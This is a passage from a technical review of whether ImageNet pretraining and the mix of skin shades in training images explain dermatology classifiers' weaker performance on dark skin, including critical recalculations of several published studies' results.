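However, these 139 categories belong to the full ImageNet. VGG-16 was trained on the competition set, which has almost no person categories, although people appear in many pictures from its other categories. In *Auditing ImageNet*, Dulhanty and Wong (2019) ran face-detection software over the competition set and estimated the age and gender of each face. Of these faces, 41.6% appeared female and 1.7% appeared older than 60. Several kinds of fish were among the categories with the highest share of male faces, presumably because anglers pose with their catch.

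Dulhanty and Wong did not estimate skin shade, so neither audit gives the share of dark skin in the set that most backbones were trained on. Their software would also have been poorly suited to estimating it, since on a separate set of portraits it identified the gender of 98.3% of women with type I skin but 62.8% of women with type VI skin.

The rarity of dark-skinned people in ImageNet may also matter less for classifying skin disease than for classifying faces. ImageNet's categories seldom depend on fine skin texture, so a network trained on its pictures of light-skinned people does not necessarily learn to recognise lesions on light skin.

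### Planted and natural biases that survive transfer

Fine-tuning might be expected to overwrite whatever a backbone learned before. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why it sometimes doesn't. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. For an image with input numbers x, a correct label y (0 or 1) and a predicted probability p, one training step changes the weights by

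Change in weights = −(step size) × (p − y) × x

Fine-tuning doesn't change the weight on an input number that is zero for every fine-tuning image. Suppose pretraining leaves the classifier with a weight of 3 on an input that detects yellow squares, and no fine-tuning image contains one. The weight will still be 3 after fine-tuning, so the classifier will still react to yellow squares. When there are fewer fine-tuning images than input numbers, fine-tuning always leaves the classifier's response to some combinations of inputs unchanged. For the same reason, fine-tuning on light skin alone could leave a network's response to dark skin partly unchanged.

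Salman and colleagues tested this by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and training a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to other tasks, such as recognising birds, food and cars, using images without squares. Their measure was

Attack success rate = the share of correctly classified test images that the network gets wrong after the researchers add the square

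The square misled these networks more often than networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet, both with a frozen backbone and, to a lesser extent, when every layer could change. Planting the square in more dog pictures made the original ImageNet network more sensitive to it, but had no clear effect on the adapted networks. Even a rare association in the pretraining data can therefore affect an adapted network.

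The team also tried to correct the problem by adding squares at random to the new task's training images, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This worked when every layer could change but did not fully work with a frozen backbone. In another test, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, other network designs were less affected by the planted square than ResNet-18 when every layer could change. The result for full fine-tuning may therefore depend partly on the choice of network.

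Yellow squares are artificial, so Salman and colleagues also tested associations between real things. They pretrained one network on pictures in which dogs, but not cats, tended to appear with people, then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal without people. People in a picture still strongly affected its answers, whether or not the backbone was frozen during fine-tuning. They pretrained another network to judge age from pictures of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old women, it was still more likely to call men old and women young.

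The team reports that this last bias also persisted after fine-tuning on a dataset with equal numbers of men and women. But in the paper's appendix, they describe the plotted result as coming from a dataset of 80% women and 20% men, so the result may be weaker evidence about balanced data than the main text suggests.

The most realistic test used ordinary ImageNet, with no bias planted in it. A network trained on ImageNet tends to label a picture "chain-link fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has no fence category, and then laid the pattern over the test pictures. The adapted network's predictions shifted heavily towards one category, whether the backbone was frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned. The pattern hardly changed the predictions of a network trained only on CIFAR-10. A yellow circle, which ImageNet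 networks associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect on the adapted network.

ImageNet pretraining can therefore leave a classifier with a weakness it would not otherwise have. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave the network no training signal to change its response to fences, but fine-tuning on skin images can change its response to skin shade, because every image shows skin of some shade. Whether a weakness on dark skin persists depends heavily on how many of those images show dark skin.

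### Correcting inherited bias with fine-tuning images

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how much correction the fine-tuning images must provide. They used a ResNet-50 and fine-tuned every layer. To study associations, they pretrained one network to tell men from women and three others to recognise one each of hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to detect 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

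The network pretrained on gender was more biased than the comparison networks for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven attributes. A classifier was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. Fine-tuning on more images weakened this effect, and the choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Many dermatology datasets have fewer images than that for any one disease, and a subtle lesion may well be harder to see than the shade of the skin around it.

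Wang and Russakovsky next changed the mix of fine-tuning images but kept the test images the same. In the test set, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The table gives results for MoCo, a public self-supervised backbone.

| Women among the fine-tuning images with eye bags | AUROC | False-positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 points |
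| 40% | 0.85 | −5 points |

Moving from 20% to 30% removed two fifths of the bias without lowering AUROC. Giving some existing images more weight, without collecting new ones, helped less. The same shift to 30% then reduced the difference from 45 points to 34.

Wang and Russakovsky's experiments on rare groups are closer to the problem of dark skin. They treated two attributes, such as blond hair and brown hair, as two appearances of one category, "light hair", and pretrained one network on only the first appearance and another on only the second. After fine-tuning on 128 images with both appearances equally represented, the network that had missed the second appearance in pretraining had an AUROC 0.124 lower on it than the other network. Raising the second appearance's share of the positive fine-tuning images from 10% to 30% made up for the missing pretraining in six of 12 such pairs of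 attributes with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

The last test compared backbones pretrained on ImageNet and on GeoDE, a set of photographs collected from many parts of the world. Both networks had to recognise 15 kinds of object in pictures of homes from a wide range of countries and incomes. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from such homes, the ImageNet network included the right object in its top five answers 8.4% of the time, and the GeoDE network 13.1%. Increasing the share to 20%, or about 13 more images from such homes, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. These scores are strangely low. If the network chose only among the 15 objects, five random guesses would include the right one 33% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a useful classifier would behave.

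Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic than Salman and colleagues about removing inherited bias, and attribute this to the latter's frozen layers. That explains much of the difference, but the two sets of results mostly agree. Networks lost an inherited bias most reliably when their layers could change and their fine-tuning images contradicted the bias. A frozen backbone may not always prevent this. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer overcame a false association, though with about 130,000 images. Dermatology classifiers often have neither trainable layers nor enough images that contradict the bias. Groh and colleagues, for example, froze their VGG-16 backbone and trained only its small head, with very few type VI images of most diseases.

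### Six pretraining methods on skin images

In *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, Seth and Pai (2024) looked for inherited bias in skin-image classifiers by comparing six self-supervised methods. Two of them, MAE and SimMIM, hide parts of an image and train a network to fill them in. The other four (BYOL, MoCo, SimCLR and VICRegL) train a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. Seth and Pai pretrained each network on either ISIC 2019 (25,331 images) or Fitzpatrick17k, then adapted it to one of the same two datasets by training either the head alone or the whole network. They compared the results with supervised networks.

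They measured fairness with the demographic parity difference and ratio, which do not depend on whether the answers are right. They did not report accuracy or sensitivity by skin shade. The table shows the average changes relative to the supervised networks. A lower difference and a higher ratio mean the groups received more similar answers.

| Method | Pretrained on | Adapted to | Parity difference | Parity ratio | AUROC |
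|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding parts | Fitzpatrick17k | Fitzpatrick17k | +0.003 ± 0.034 | +0.150 ± 0.114 | +0.046 ± 0.026 |
| Hiding parts | ISIC 2019 | Fitzpatrick17k | +0.002 ± 0.014 | +0.166 ± 0.095 | +0.049 ± 0.017 |
| Hiding parts | Fitzpatrick17k | ISIC 2019 | −0.017 ± 0.015 | +0.032 ± 0.022 | +0.030 ± 0.007 |
| Hiding parts | ISIC 2019 | ISIC 2019 | −0.035 ± 0.004 | +0.066 ± 0.016 | +0.023 ± 0.004 |
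| Altered copies | Fitzpatrick17k | Fitzpatrick17k | 0.000 ± 0.037 | +0.168 ± 0.083 | +0.089 ± 0.019 |
| Altered copies | ISIC 2019 | Fitzpatrick17k | +0.023 ± 0.030 | +0.125 ± 0.082 | +0.077 ± 0.030 |
| Altered copies | Fitzpatrick17k | ISIC 2019 | +0.008 ± 0.025 | −0.015 ± 0.034 | +0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Altered copies | ISIC 2019 | ISIC 2019 | +0.010 ± 0.027 | −0.020 ± 0.050 | +0.053 ± 0.016 |

AUROC rose in every row by more than its spread. The fairness results are much less clear. Six of the eight changes in the parity difference are smaller than their spread, and so are two of the eight changes in the ratio. The other six changes in the ratio are larger than their spread, and all are towards parity.

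Seth and Pai nevertheless conclude that pretraining involves a trade-off with fairness and can make errors more likely for patients with darker skin. Their table does not support this, because most of the clear changes are in the opposite direction and none is a change in error rates.

They also conclude that pretraining on more dark skin makes a classifier fairer. If so, the rows that use Fitzpatrick17k for pretraining should show greater parity, because it has the larger share of dark skin. Among the methods that hide parts of an image, pretraining on ISIC 2019 did better by both measures when the classifier was adapted to ISIC 2019, and very slightly better when it was adapted to Fitzpatrick17k. Among the other four methods, pretraining on Fitzpatrick17k had a small advantage, well within the spread.

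The two datasets differ in image type as well as skin shade, since ISIC 2019 contains mostly magnified images and Fitzpatrick17k contains ordinary photographs. ISIC 2019 doesn't come with skin-type labels, and the paper says only that the skin-type labels it used follow the six-point Fitzpatrick system. None of the six methods used ImageNet for pretraining, so the study can't show what ImageNet contributes.

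### Missing detail or a badly trained head?

Better evidence on whether a backbone loses detail on dark skin comes from Derm Foundation, a dermatology backbone from Google that turns each image into 6,144 numbers. Xu, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Efficacy of Foundation Embedding Models in Healthcare*, kept it frozen and trained simple heads to separate benign from malignant lesions in DDI. A member of Google's team told them that Derm Foundation had not used DDI in training. They trained each head on one group of Fitzpatrick types and tested it on every group, which gave these AUROCs:

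| Head trained on | Tested on I–II | Tested on III–IV | Tested on V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| III–IV | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| V–VI | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

A head trained on types V and VI reached 0.82 on other images of those types, slightly above the 0.78 for a head trained and tested on types I and II. The features therefore hold enough detail to separate many cancers from benign lesions on dark skin, at least within this collection. A head trained on light skin makes poor use of that detail and scores only 0.68 on dark skin.

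Skin shade may not explain the whole drop from 0.82 to 0.68. The cancers on dark skin in DDI are mostly uncommon types, while those on light skin are mostly common ones, so a head trained on light skin has also been trained on few examples of the cancers found on dark skin. The diagonal scores may also be too high, because DDI includes several images of some patients, and the same patient could appear in both training and test images.

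Xu, Gui and colleagues also measured the similarity between the features of different images, where 1 means that two feature vectors point in the same direction. Similarity averaged 0.50 between benign and malignant lesions on skin types I and II, but was only 0.37 between benign lesions on types I and II and benign lesions on types V and VI. The features therefore vary more with skin-type group than with diagnosis. A head could easily use this variation to treat shades differently, but it need not. The team notes that the variation did not seem to harm accuracy.

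*DermFM* (2025) later evaluated the same backbone by training small classifiers for five conditions on the features it extracted from two skin-image collections, PAD-UFES-20 and DERM12345. Sensitivity was noticeably lower for skin types IV to VI. Giving more weight to under-represented images and sampling the groups more evenly narrowed the gap but did not close it.

*DermFM* concludes that the pretrained features contain the bias. However, reweighting narrowed the gap by changing the head without changing the features, which suggests that at least some of the gap has another cause. The remaining gap could come from the features or from a shortage of examples. Alipour and colleagues found hardly any type VI skin in PAD-UFES-20, and no weighting scheme can add variety to a handful of images. The choice of threshold could also contribute. Training and testing a head within each skin-type group,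 as Xu, Gui and colleagues did, would help to separate these causes.

### Does ImageNet cause the dermatology gap?

A direct test would change only the skin shade of the people in the pretraining images. It would have four steps:

1. Build several versions of the pretraining set with the same number of images, the same categories and similar lighting, in which 0%, 6% or 50% of the people have dark skin.
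2. Train the same network design on each version several times, because two runs on identical images also give different results.
3. Adapt every network to the same skin-disease images, once with a frozen backbone and once with full fine-tuning.
4. Compare sensitivity and AUROC by skin shade on an external test set with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

If the shade gap shrank as the share of dark skin in the pretraining images rose, those images would be part of the cause. *PASS* (2021), an alternative to ImageNet that contains no people, could provide a further comparison. A backbone pretrained on it can't have learned anything from photographs of people's skin, so an equally large gap would suggest another cause. DDI could easily miss a small effect, so the test set would need to be bigger.

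No published study appears to have run this experiment. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) probably came closest in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They changed the source of the pretraining images but kept the network design the same. They took a face from each of 2,982 videos, searched a second collection for the face with the most similar features, and checked whether the two people had the same gender. Here, lighter skin means Fitzpatrick types I to III, and darker skin means types IV to VI.

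| Pretraining | Darker | Lighter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 73.6% | 82.1% | 8.5 points |
| ImageNet, self-supervised | 69.7% | 80.8% | 11.1 points |
| Instagram, self-supervised | 86.8% | 94.2% | 7.4 points |
| Instagram, self-supervised, larger network | 92.9% | 96.2% | 3.3 points |

The second and third rows are the fairest to compare because their models share a network design and training method. Training on Instagram images instead of ImageNet narrowed the gap by 3.7 points. But the Instagram set had a billion images, compared with 1.28 million in ImageNet, and Goyal and colleagues describe its content as far more centred on people. They report the countries and genders in it but not the skin shades, so the improvement could have come from having more faces of every shade.

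The choice of measure also matters. With ImageNet, the error rate was 30.3% for darker skin and 19.2% for lighter skin, a ratio of 1.6. With Instagram, the rates were 13.2% and 5.8%, a ratio of 2.3. Both rates were lower with Instagram, but the rate for lighter skin fell proportionally more. Matching faces by gender is also very different from diagnosing a lesion, and Goyal and colleagues did not adapt the networks to a new task before this test.

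Studies that compare backbones on skin disease mostly report overall performance. Xu, Gui and colleagues tested 80 backbones on DDI with simple heads. Pretraining on ordinary photographs raised the average AUROC to 0.70, from 0.60 for networks with random weights. Networks pretrained on photographs with text averaged 0.79, and two dermatology models averaged 0.80. The team did not break this comparison down by skin shade.

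Dewan, Napa and colleagues, in *Advancing Equity in AI-based Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, compared pretraining methods more directly. They adapted a ResNet-50 to DDI after pretraining on ImageNet with labels, on ImageNet without labels or on ISIC 2019 without labels. Pretraining on ImageNet with labels gave the best overall accuracy and F1 score. The test set had only 132 images, 34 of them malignant, and the results are again overall figures, so they can't show which backbone has the smallest gap between skin shades.

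In the VGG-16 experiment on Fitzpatrick17k, Groh and colleagues used the same frozen ImageNet backbone in every test, yet skin types III and V swapped places in accuracy when the training images showed only light skin. The backbone therefore can't have determined by itself which skin type had the higher accuracy. It may still have made the gap larger or smaller, but only a comparison between backbones could measure that.

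## How the skin shades in the training images affect accuracy

Researchers often blame lower accuracy on dark skin on a shortage of dark-skin training images, as Tjiu and Lu did when they pooled published results. *LesionTABE* (2026) counts 742 malignant images of type II skin in Fitzpatrick17k but only 60 of type VI. Researchers can test whether this shortage causes the accuracy gap by changing the mix of skin shades while keeping the number of training images the same. If the shortage is the whole cause, a network trained on equal numbers of light- and dark-skin images should do equally well on both.

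Groh and colleagues trained VGG-16 on different mixes of skin types and found that it was usually more accurate on types close to those it was trained on, but the training sets also differed greatly in size.

### Equal numbers of light and dark images

Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, kept the numbers equal. Aggarwal took two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet-pretrained network, and retrained only the final layer to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. One copy trained on 150 images of types I to III and the other on 150 images of types IV and V, with 75 images of each cancer in both sets. Aggarwal then tested each network on 30 new images from its own group. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

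| Correct answers | Light-skin network | Dark-skin network |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 17 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Aggarwal concluded that equal performance would take more training images of dark skin than of light skin. The evidence is a difference of two test images, or 7 percentage points of accuracy, with a margin of error of about 25 points. Random guessing would also get 15 of 30 images right on average. The AUROCs don't settle the question either, because Aggarwal's text gives an average of 0.500 for the dark-skin network, while the two values in the table, 0.57 and 0.53, average 0.55. Aggarwal didn't test either network on the other group's images, so the experiment also can't show whether training on dark skin helps a network classify dark skin.

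Aggarwal's explanation, that diseases vary more in appearance on dark skin and stand out less from the skin around them, may still be right. In *Basal cell carcinoma in dark skin*, Valadares, Freitas and colleagues (2026) examined 76 of these tumours on Brazilian patients with type IV or V skin. Under the dermatoscope, pigment covered more than 70% of the surface in 45% of the tumours. They cite an earlier figure of 7% to 13% for lighter skin, which covers only tumours with some pigment. In a quarter of their cases, the pigment was so diffuse that the tumour could pass for a melanoma, a blue mole or a growth of blood vessels.

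*Clinical and Dermoscopic Patterns of Basal Cell Carcinoma and Its Mimickers* (Karampinis, Georgopoulou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of basal cell carcinoma on dark skin. Of the 22 studies that listed other possible diagnoses, eight included melanoma. Telling these two cancers apart could therefore be harder on dark skin, although Valadares and colleagues had no light-skinned patients of their own for comparison. The accuracy of Aggarwal's networks was too close to chance to reveal any such difference.

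### Balanced shades with unbalanced diagnoses

In *Skin Cancer Machine Learning Model Tone Bias*, Pope, Hassanuzzaman and colleagues (2024) found 3,623 dermoscopic images in the ISIC Archive with a recorded Fitzpatrick type and a benign or malignant diagnosis. None showed type V or VI skin, so they classed types I and II as light and types III and IV as dark. They trained a small network of their own design, with no pretrained backbone, first on a set with 83% light-skin images and then on a balanced set. Balancing left only about 500 images for training and testing.

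They measured bias with the demographic parity ratio, dividing the figure for dark skin by the one for light skin, and treated anything below 0.80 as a sign of bias. The ratio rose from 0.58 before balancing to 0.68 after. They concluded that the imbalance was not the cause, but their counts of right and wrong answers suggest a different interpretation.

| | Unbalanced, light | Unbalanced, dark | Balanced, light | Balanced, dark |
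|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 898 | 189 | 76 | 79 |
| Actually malignant | 26.7% | 14.3% | 57.9% | 30.4% |
| Called malignant | 27.5% | 15.9% | 55.3% | 34.2% |
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 85.7% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Sensitivity | 65.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% | 58.3% |
| Specificity | 86.3% | 90.7% | 68.8% | 76.4% |

Cancer was about twice as common in the light-skin test images as in the dark-skin ones, both before and after balancing. A perfect classifier would therefore have had a ratio of 0.53 on the first test set and 0.52 on the second, and would have looked more biased than either real network. (The counts also give 0.62 for the balanced network. The published 0.68 comes from a calculation that uses 38 positive answers for light skin instead of 42.)

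Pope and colleagues balanced the diagnoses and the skin shades separately, so the proportion of malignant images still differed between shades. They first discarded benign images until the benign and malignant totals matched, then discarded light-skin images until the shade totals matched.

Accuracy after balancing was almost identical, at about 71%. Sensitivity was still 14 points lower on dark skin, but that test included only 24 dark-skin cancers, and the margin of error is about 24 points. If the gap is real, the uneven diagnoses could explain it, because they can lead a network to give darker images lower scores. Both networks had lower sensitivity and higher specificity on dark skin, which fits this explanation. The study therefore can't rule out a shortage of dark-skin images as a cause of bias, and it provides no evidence about types V and VI.

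### Training on one group or all three

In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained DenseNet-161 networks to separate benign from malignant lesions, using clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k and DDI combined. They don't state whether the networks started from ImageNet weights. They trained three networks on a single group of Fitzpatrick types each, and a fourth on an equal mix of the groups. Each network had 165 images, about half of them malignant, with a fifth of the 165 set aside for validation. The test set had 50 images per group, again half malignant, and the AUROCs are averages over 20 runs with different random splits.

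| Training images | Tested on I–II | Tested on III–IV | Tested on V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| I–II | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| III–IV | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| V–VI | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

When the training set had equal numbers of images of each skin shade, AUROC was 0.10 higher on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Shah and colleagues rightly conclude that balanced data can still produce a biased network, but the bias here favours dark skin. Even the network trained only on skin types I and II did as well on types V and VI as on types I and II.

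The training mix affected the scores. On types V and VI, AUROC was 0.05 higher for the network trained on those types than for the one trained on types I and II. On types I and II, training on the matching group raised AUROC by 0.08. These effects were too small to change which group scored highest, because every network did at least slightly better on types V and VI than on types I and II.

The dark-skin test images may have been easier. Shah and colleagues kept only basal and squamous cell carcinomas as the malignant images from Fitzpatrick17k, and they filtered DDI similarly. This filtering probably removed many of the uncommon cancers that make DDI's dark-skin group hard to classify. In the Derm Foundation experiment, which included those cancers, a head trained on light skin scored only 0.68 on dark skin.

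DDI supplied 38% of the available images of skin types V and VI, but only 12% of those of types I and II. If most of the dark-skin cancers came from one of the two collections and most of the benign lesions from the other, a network could use the style of the photograph as a clue to the diagnosis.

Duplicates could have raised some of the dark-skin scores further. Shah and colleagues describe no step for removing them, and only 216 images of types V and VI were available. The network that trained on those types used 165 of them and the test used another 50, so if a photograph appeared twice, one copy would often have been in the training set and the other in the test set. This would have been much rarer for types I and II, which had 1,173 images to choose from. Duplicates can't explain why the network trained only on light skin scored 0.88 on dark skin, but they may explain part of the rise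 to 0.93.

Shah and colleagues also report that training a separate network for each group improved AUROC for all three. Only the gain for types I and II was statistically significant, and the gain for types V and VI was too small to change the rounded score of 0.93. The mixed network reached that score with about a third as many dark-skin images, so the extra images used to train the separate network seem to have added little.

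In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues merged types I to IV into one group and again trained on 165 images. Compared with networks trained on each original group alone, AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.84 on types I and II and from 0.89 to 0.86 on types III and IV. Only the drop on types I and II was significant. They see this as evidence that broad skin-type labels harm performance. A simpler explanation is that the merged set contained about half as many images of each original group. Either way, the result suggests that images of similar skin are somewhat more useful than the same number of images of different skin.

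### Training on light skin and testing on dark

Ruga, Zumpano and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Dermatological Datasets*, tested a melanoma classifier trained mostly on light skin on images of dark skin. Their system combines a pretrained ResNet50 with several simpler classifiers. They first trained and tested it on HAM10000, using 1,134 melanomas and 1,134 ordinary moles, and it was 92% accurate. They then searched seven public collections for melanomas and moles on type V and VI skin and found 16 usable images, nine of them melanomas. The system was 56% accurate on these images.

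That is 9 correct answers out of 16, the same score as calling every image a melanoma. With so few images, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A drop from 92% is still very unlikely to be chance, but the type of image changed along with the skin shade. HAM10000 contains dermoscopic images, whereas 15 of the 16 dark-skin images were ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Another network trained on HAM10000 had lost about 0.20 of AUROC on light skin alone when tested on the ordinary photographs in DDI. Ruga and colleagues did not include light-skin photographs of melanomas and moles from the same atlases, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the type of image.

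They also expanded the 16 images to 80 by rotating, scaling and brightening them, and report that accuracy rose to 65%. But they also report 40 missed melanomas and one false alarm, which would mean the system was right on only 39 of 80 images, or 49%. Altered copies add no new patients, so the larger set provides little more evidence about dark skin than the original 16 images.

### Why equal numbers may not give equal accuracy

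"Harder to classify" can mean two things, and they call for different remedies. A simplified learning curve shows the difference:

Error rate = floor + c / √n

A group's error rate can be modeled as a floor plus c/√n, where n is the number of training images from that group, c is larger when the network learns the group more slowly, and the floor is the error that remains however many images the network sees. Suppose light skin has a floor of 10% and a c of 100 percentage points, so that 100 images give an error rate of 20%. If dark skin has the same floor but a c of 200 points, 100 images give an error rate of 30%, and it takes 400 images to reach 20%. If dark skin instead has the same c but a floor of 20%, the error rate is still 21% with 10,000 images.

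Aggarwal's advice to collect more images of dark skin than of light skin assumes the first case, and so does adding synthetic dark-skin images. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) warns of something closer to the second case, in which adding images from the harder group doesn't close the gap. Researchers could tell the cases apart by training on 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per group and checking whether the error rates converge. None of these four studies did this.

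Networks seem able to learn to overcome, at least partly, low contrast between a lesion and the skin around it. In *DDI-CoCo* (2024), networks trained on ISIC 2019 had a higher AUROC on DDI images in which the lesion and the skin differed more in colour. Fine-tuning on a more diverse set of images narrowed that gap.

Doctors were also less accurate on dark skin in *Deep learning aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease*, in which 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Both groups' accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin than on light skin. The signs of disease may be harder to see on dark skin, but doctors, like the networks, may also have had too few examples of it to learn from.

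Low accuracy caused by poor image quality can also be mistaken for an effect of having few training images of a skin shade. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that accuracy tended to be higher for shades with more training images, and took this as evidence that skin-tone bias was the main cause of the differences in accuracy. Part of the pattern comes from images with an ITA above 90°, where both accuracy and the number of images fell. An ITA that high requires a negative b*, so these images probably reflect bluish lighting rather than extremely light skin. Similarly, *CAMEO* (2026) describes HAM10000 images that ITA classed as dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion's pigment. Such rare images would be hard to classify whatever the patient's skin shade.

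Even when researchers equalise the number of images for each skin shade, as in the ISIC experiment, the mix of diagnoses can still differ between shades. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) deliberately kept this imbalance. It reduced the number of Fitzpatrick17k images of skin types I to IV but left the share of each diagnosis within each type unchanged, to study whether networks then miss cancers on dark skin.

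### When the training mix matters

Experiments on sex and age suggest that the mix of patients in the training images explains some performance gaps but not others. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-based networks on ISIC images with controlled proportions of men and women and of different ages. Differences between the sexes came mainly from the training mix, but the networks did best on younger patients whatever the mix.

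Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, offer an explanation for such differences. They pretrained networks on several kinds of data, then retrained the last layer on equal-sized training sets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On HAM10000, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set included none of them. On chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the training set included any.

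They propose that a group's share matters when the backbone gives different features to images of different groups with the same diagnosis. They measure this with the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if the two groups' features have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For a frozen backbone, and groups with the same mix of diagnoses, a change in the training mix can have only a limited effect:

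Change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × TV + change in overall accuracy

If TV is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, the group's accuracy can change by at most 5 points. When TV is large, a large change is possible but not guaranteed, although Alloula and colleagues found that large TVs and large changes usually occurred together.

They did not test skin shade, but the Derm Foundation results on DDI fit their proposal. That backbone's features varied more with skin shade than with diagnosis, and its heads did much better on dark skin after training on images of dark skin. Comparing how much a backbone's features vary with shade and with diagnosis before collecting images could show whether it needs more dark-skin examples.

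### How much of the gap representation explains

The table shows which explanations remain possible for the difference that each of the four studies reported between light and dark skin.

| Possible explanation | Aggarwal | Pope and colleagues, balanced set | Shah and colleagues, equal mix | Ruga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal numbers of training images | No | No | No | Yes |
| One group's visual signs are harder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
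| Image quality or source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uneven diagnoses | No | Yes | Partly | Unlikely |
| Chance | Yes | Yes, for sensitivity | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* concludes that demographic balance alone does not resolve bias, and Shah and colleagues' results with a mixed network support this. But none of these experiments reliably shows that classifiers still perform worse on dark skin after balancing. Only two report such a result. Aggarwal's depends on two images, and in the ISIC study accuracy was equal but the diagnoses differed.

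The mix of skin shades in the training images probably accounts for a moderate part of the performance gap between light and dark skin in many classifiers. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.08 higher when classifiers were trained on the same skin-shade group they were tested on than when they were trained on the group at the other end of the scale. Many of the reported gaps between light and dark skin are about that large. Adding images of dark skin should therefore help most classifiers trained on very few, but equal numbers do not guarantee equal performance.

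To determine more firmly how the skin shades in training images affect accuracy, researchers need to test classifiers on far more cancers on dark skin. They would need about 290 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% sensitivity. Fitzpatrick17k has 206 malignant images of skin types V and VI, including duplicates, and DDI has 48.

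## Disease mix, image background and other causes of a measured gap

A classifier can score differently on light and dark skin even if it recognises every disease equally well on both. This happens when some diseases are easier to recognise than others and the two groups of test images contain different diseases. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of psoriasis images and 40% of eczema images right, whatever the patient's skin shade. If the light-skin images are half psoriasis and half eczema, and the dark-skin images are 80% psoriasis and 20% eczema, then

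Accuracy on light skin = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

Accuracy on dark skin = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%

The 12-point gap comes entirely from the choice of test images. Disease mix can also hide a real gap. If the classifier is 10 points less accurate on dark skin for both diseases (70% for psoriasis and 30% for the other), and 75% of the dark-skin images show psoriasis, its overall accuracy on dark skin is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, the same as on light skin.

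Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing accuracy one disease at a time, or by reweighting the results so that both groups have the same mix of diseases. Either method needs enough images of each disease in each group, and Fitzpatrick17k has too few for type VI skin.

### Class mix in Fitzpatrick17k

Skin type II has the most images in Fitzpatrick17k, yet classifiers often do worse on it than on much rarer types. Du and colleagues found this pattern with their fine-tuned ResNet-18, which sorted images into benign growths, malignant growths and other conditions. The table shows their class counts and the network's accuracy after two kinds of training.

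| | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the dataset | 2,947 | 4,808 | 3,308 | 2,781 | 1,533 | 635 |
| Share that are not growths | 69.6% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy, trained on all types | 82.94% | 82.21% | 86.45% | 87.77% | 89.75% | 88.33% |
| Accuracy, trained on types I and II | – | – | 80.20% | 80.65% | 79.58% | 81.42% |

A program that always answered "not a growth" would be right about 71% of the time on type II and 83% of the time on type VI, which makes the network's high score on type VI less impressive. The published percentages fit a type VI test group of 120 images, 102 of which were not growths. The network classified 106 of the 120 images correctly, four more than the program would have.

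Class mix explains much less of the 7.5-point gap between types II and V. If the network were right on 90% of non-growths and 70% of growths for every skin type, the different mixes would make its overall accuracy 84.1% on type II and 86.0% on type V, a gap of about 2 points. A finer breakdown by disease might explain more.

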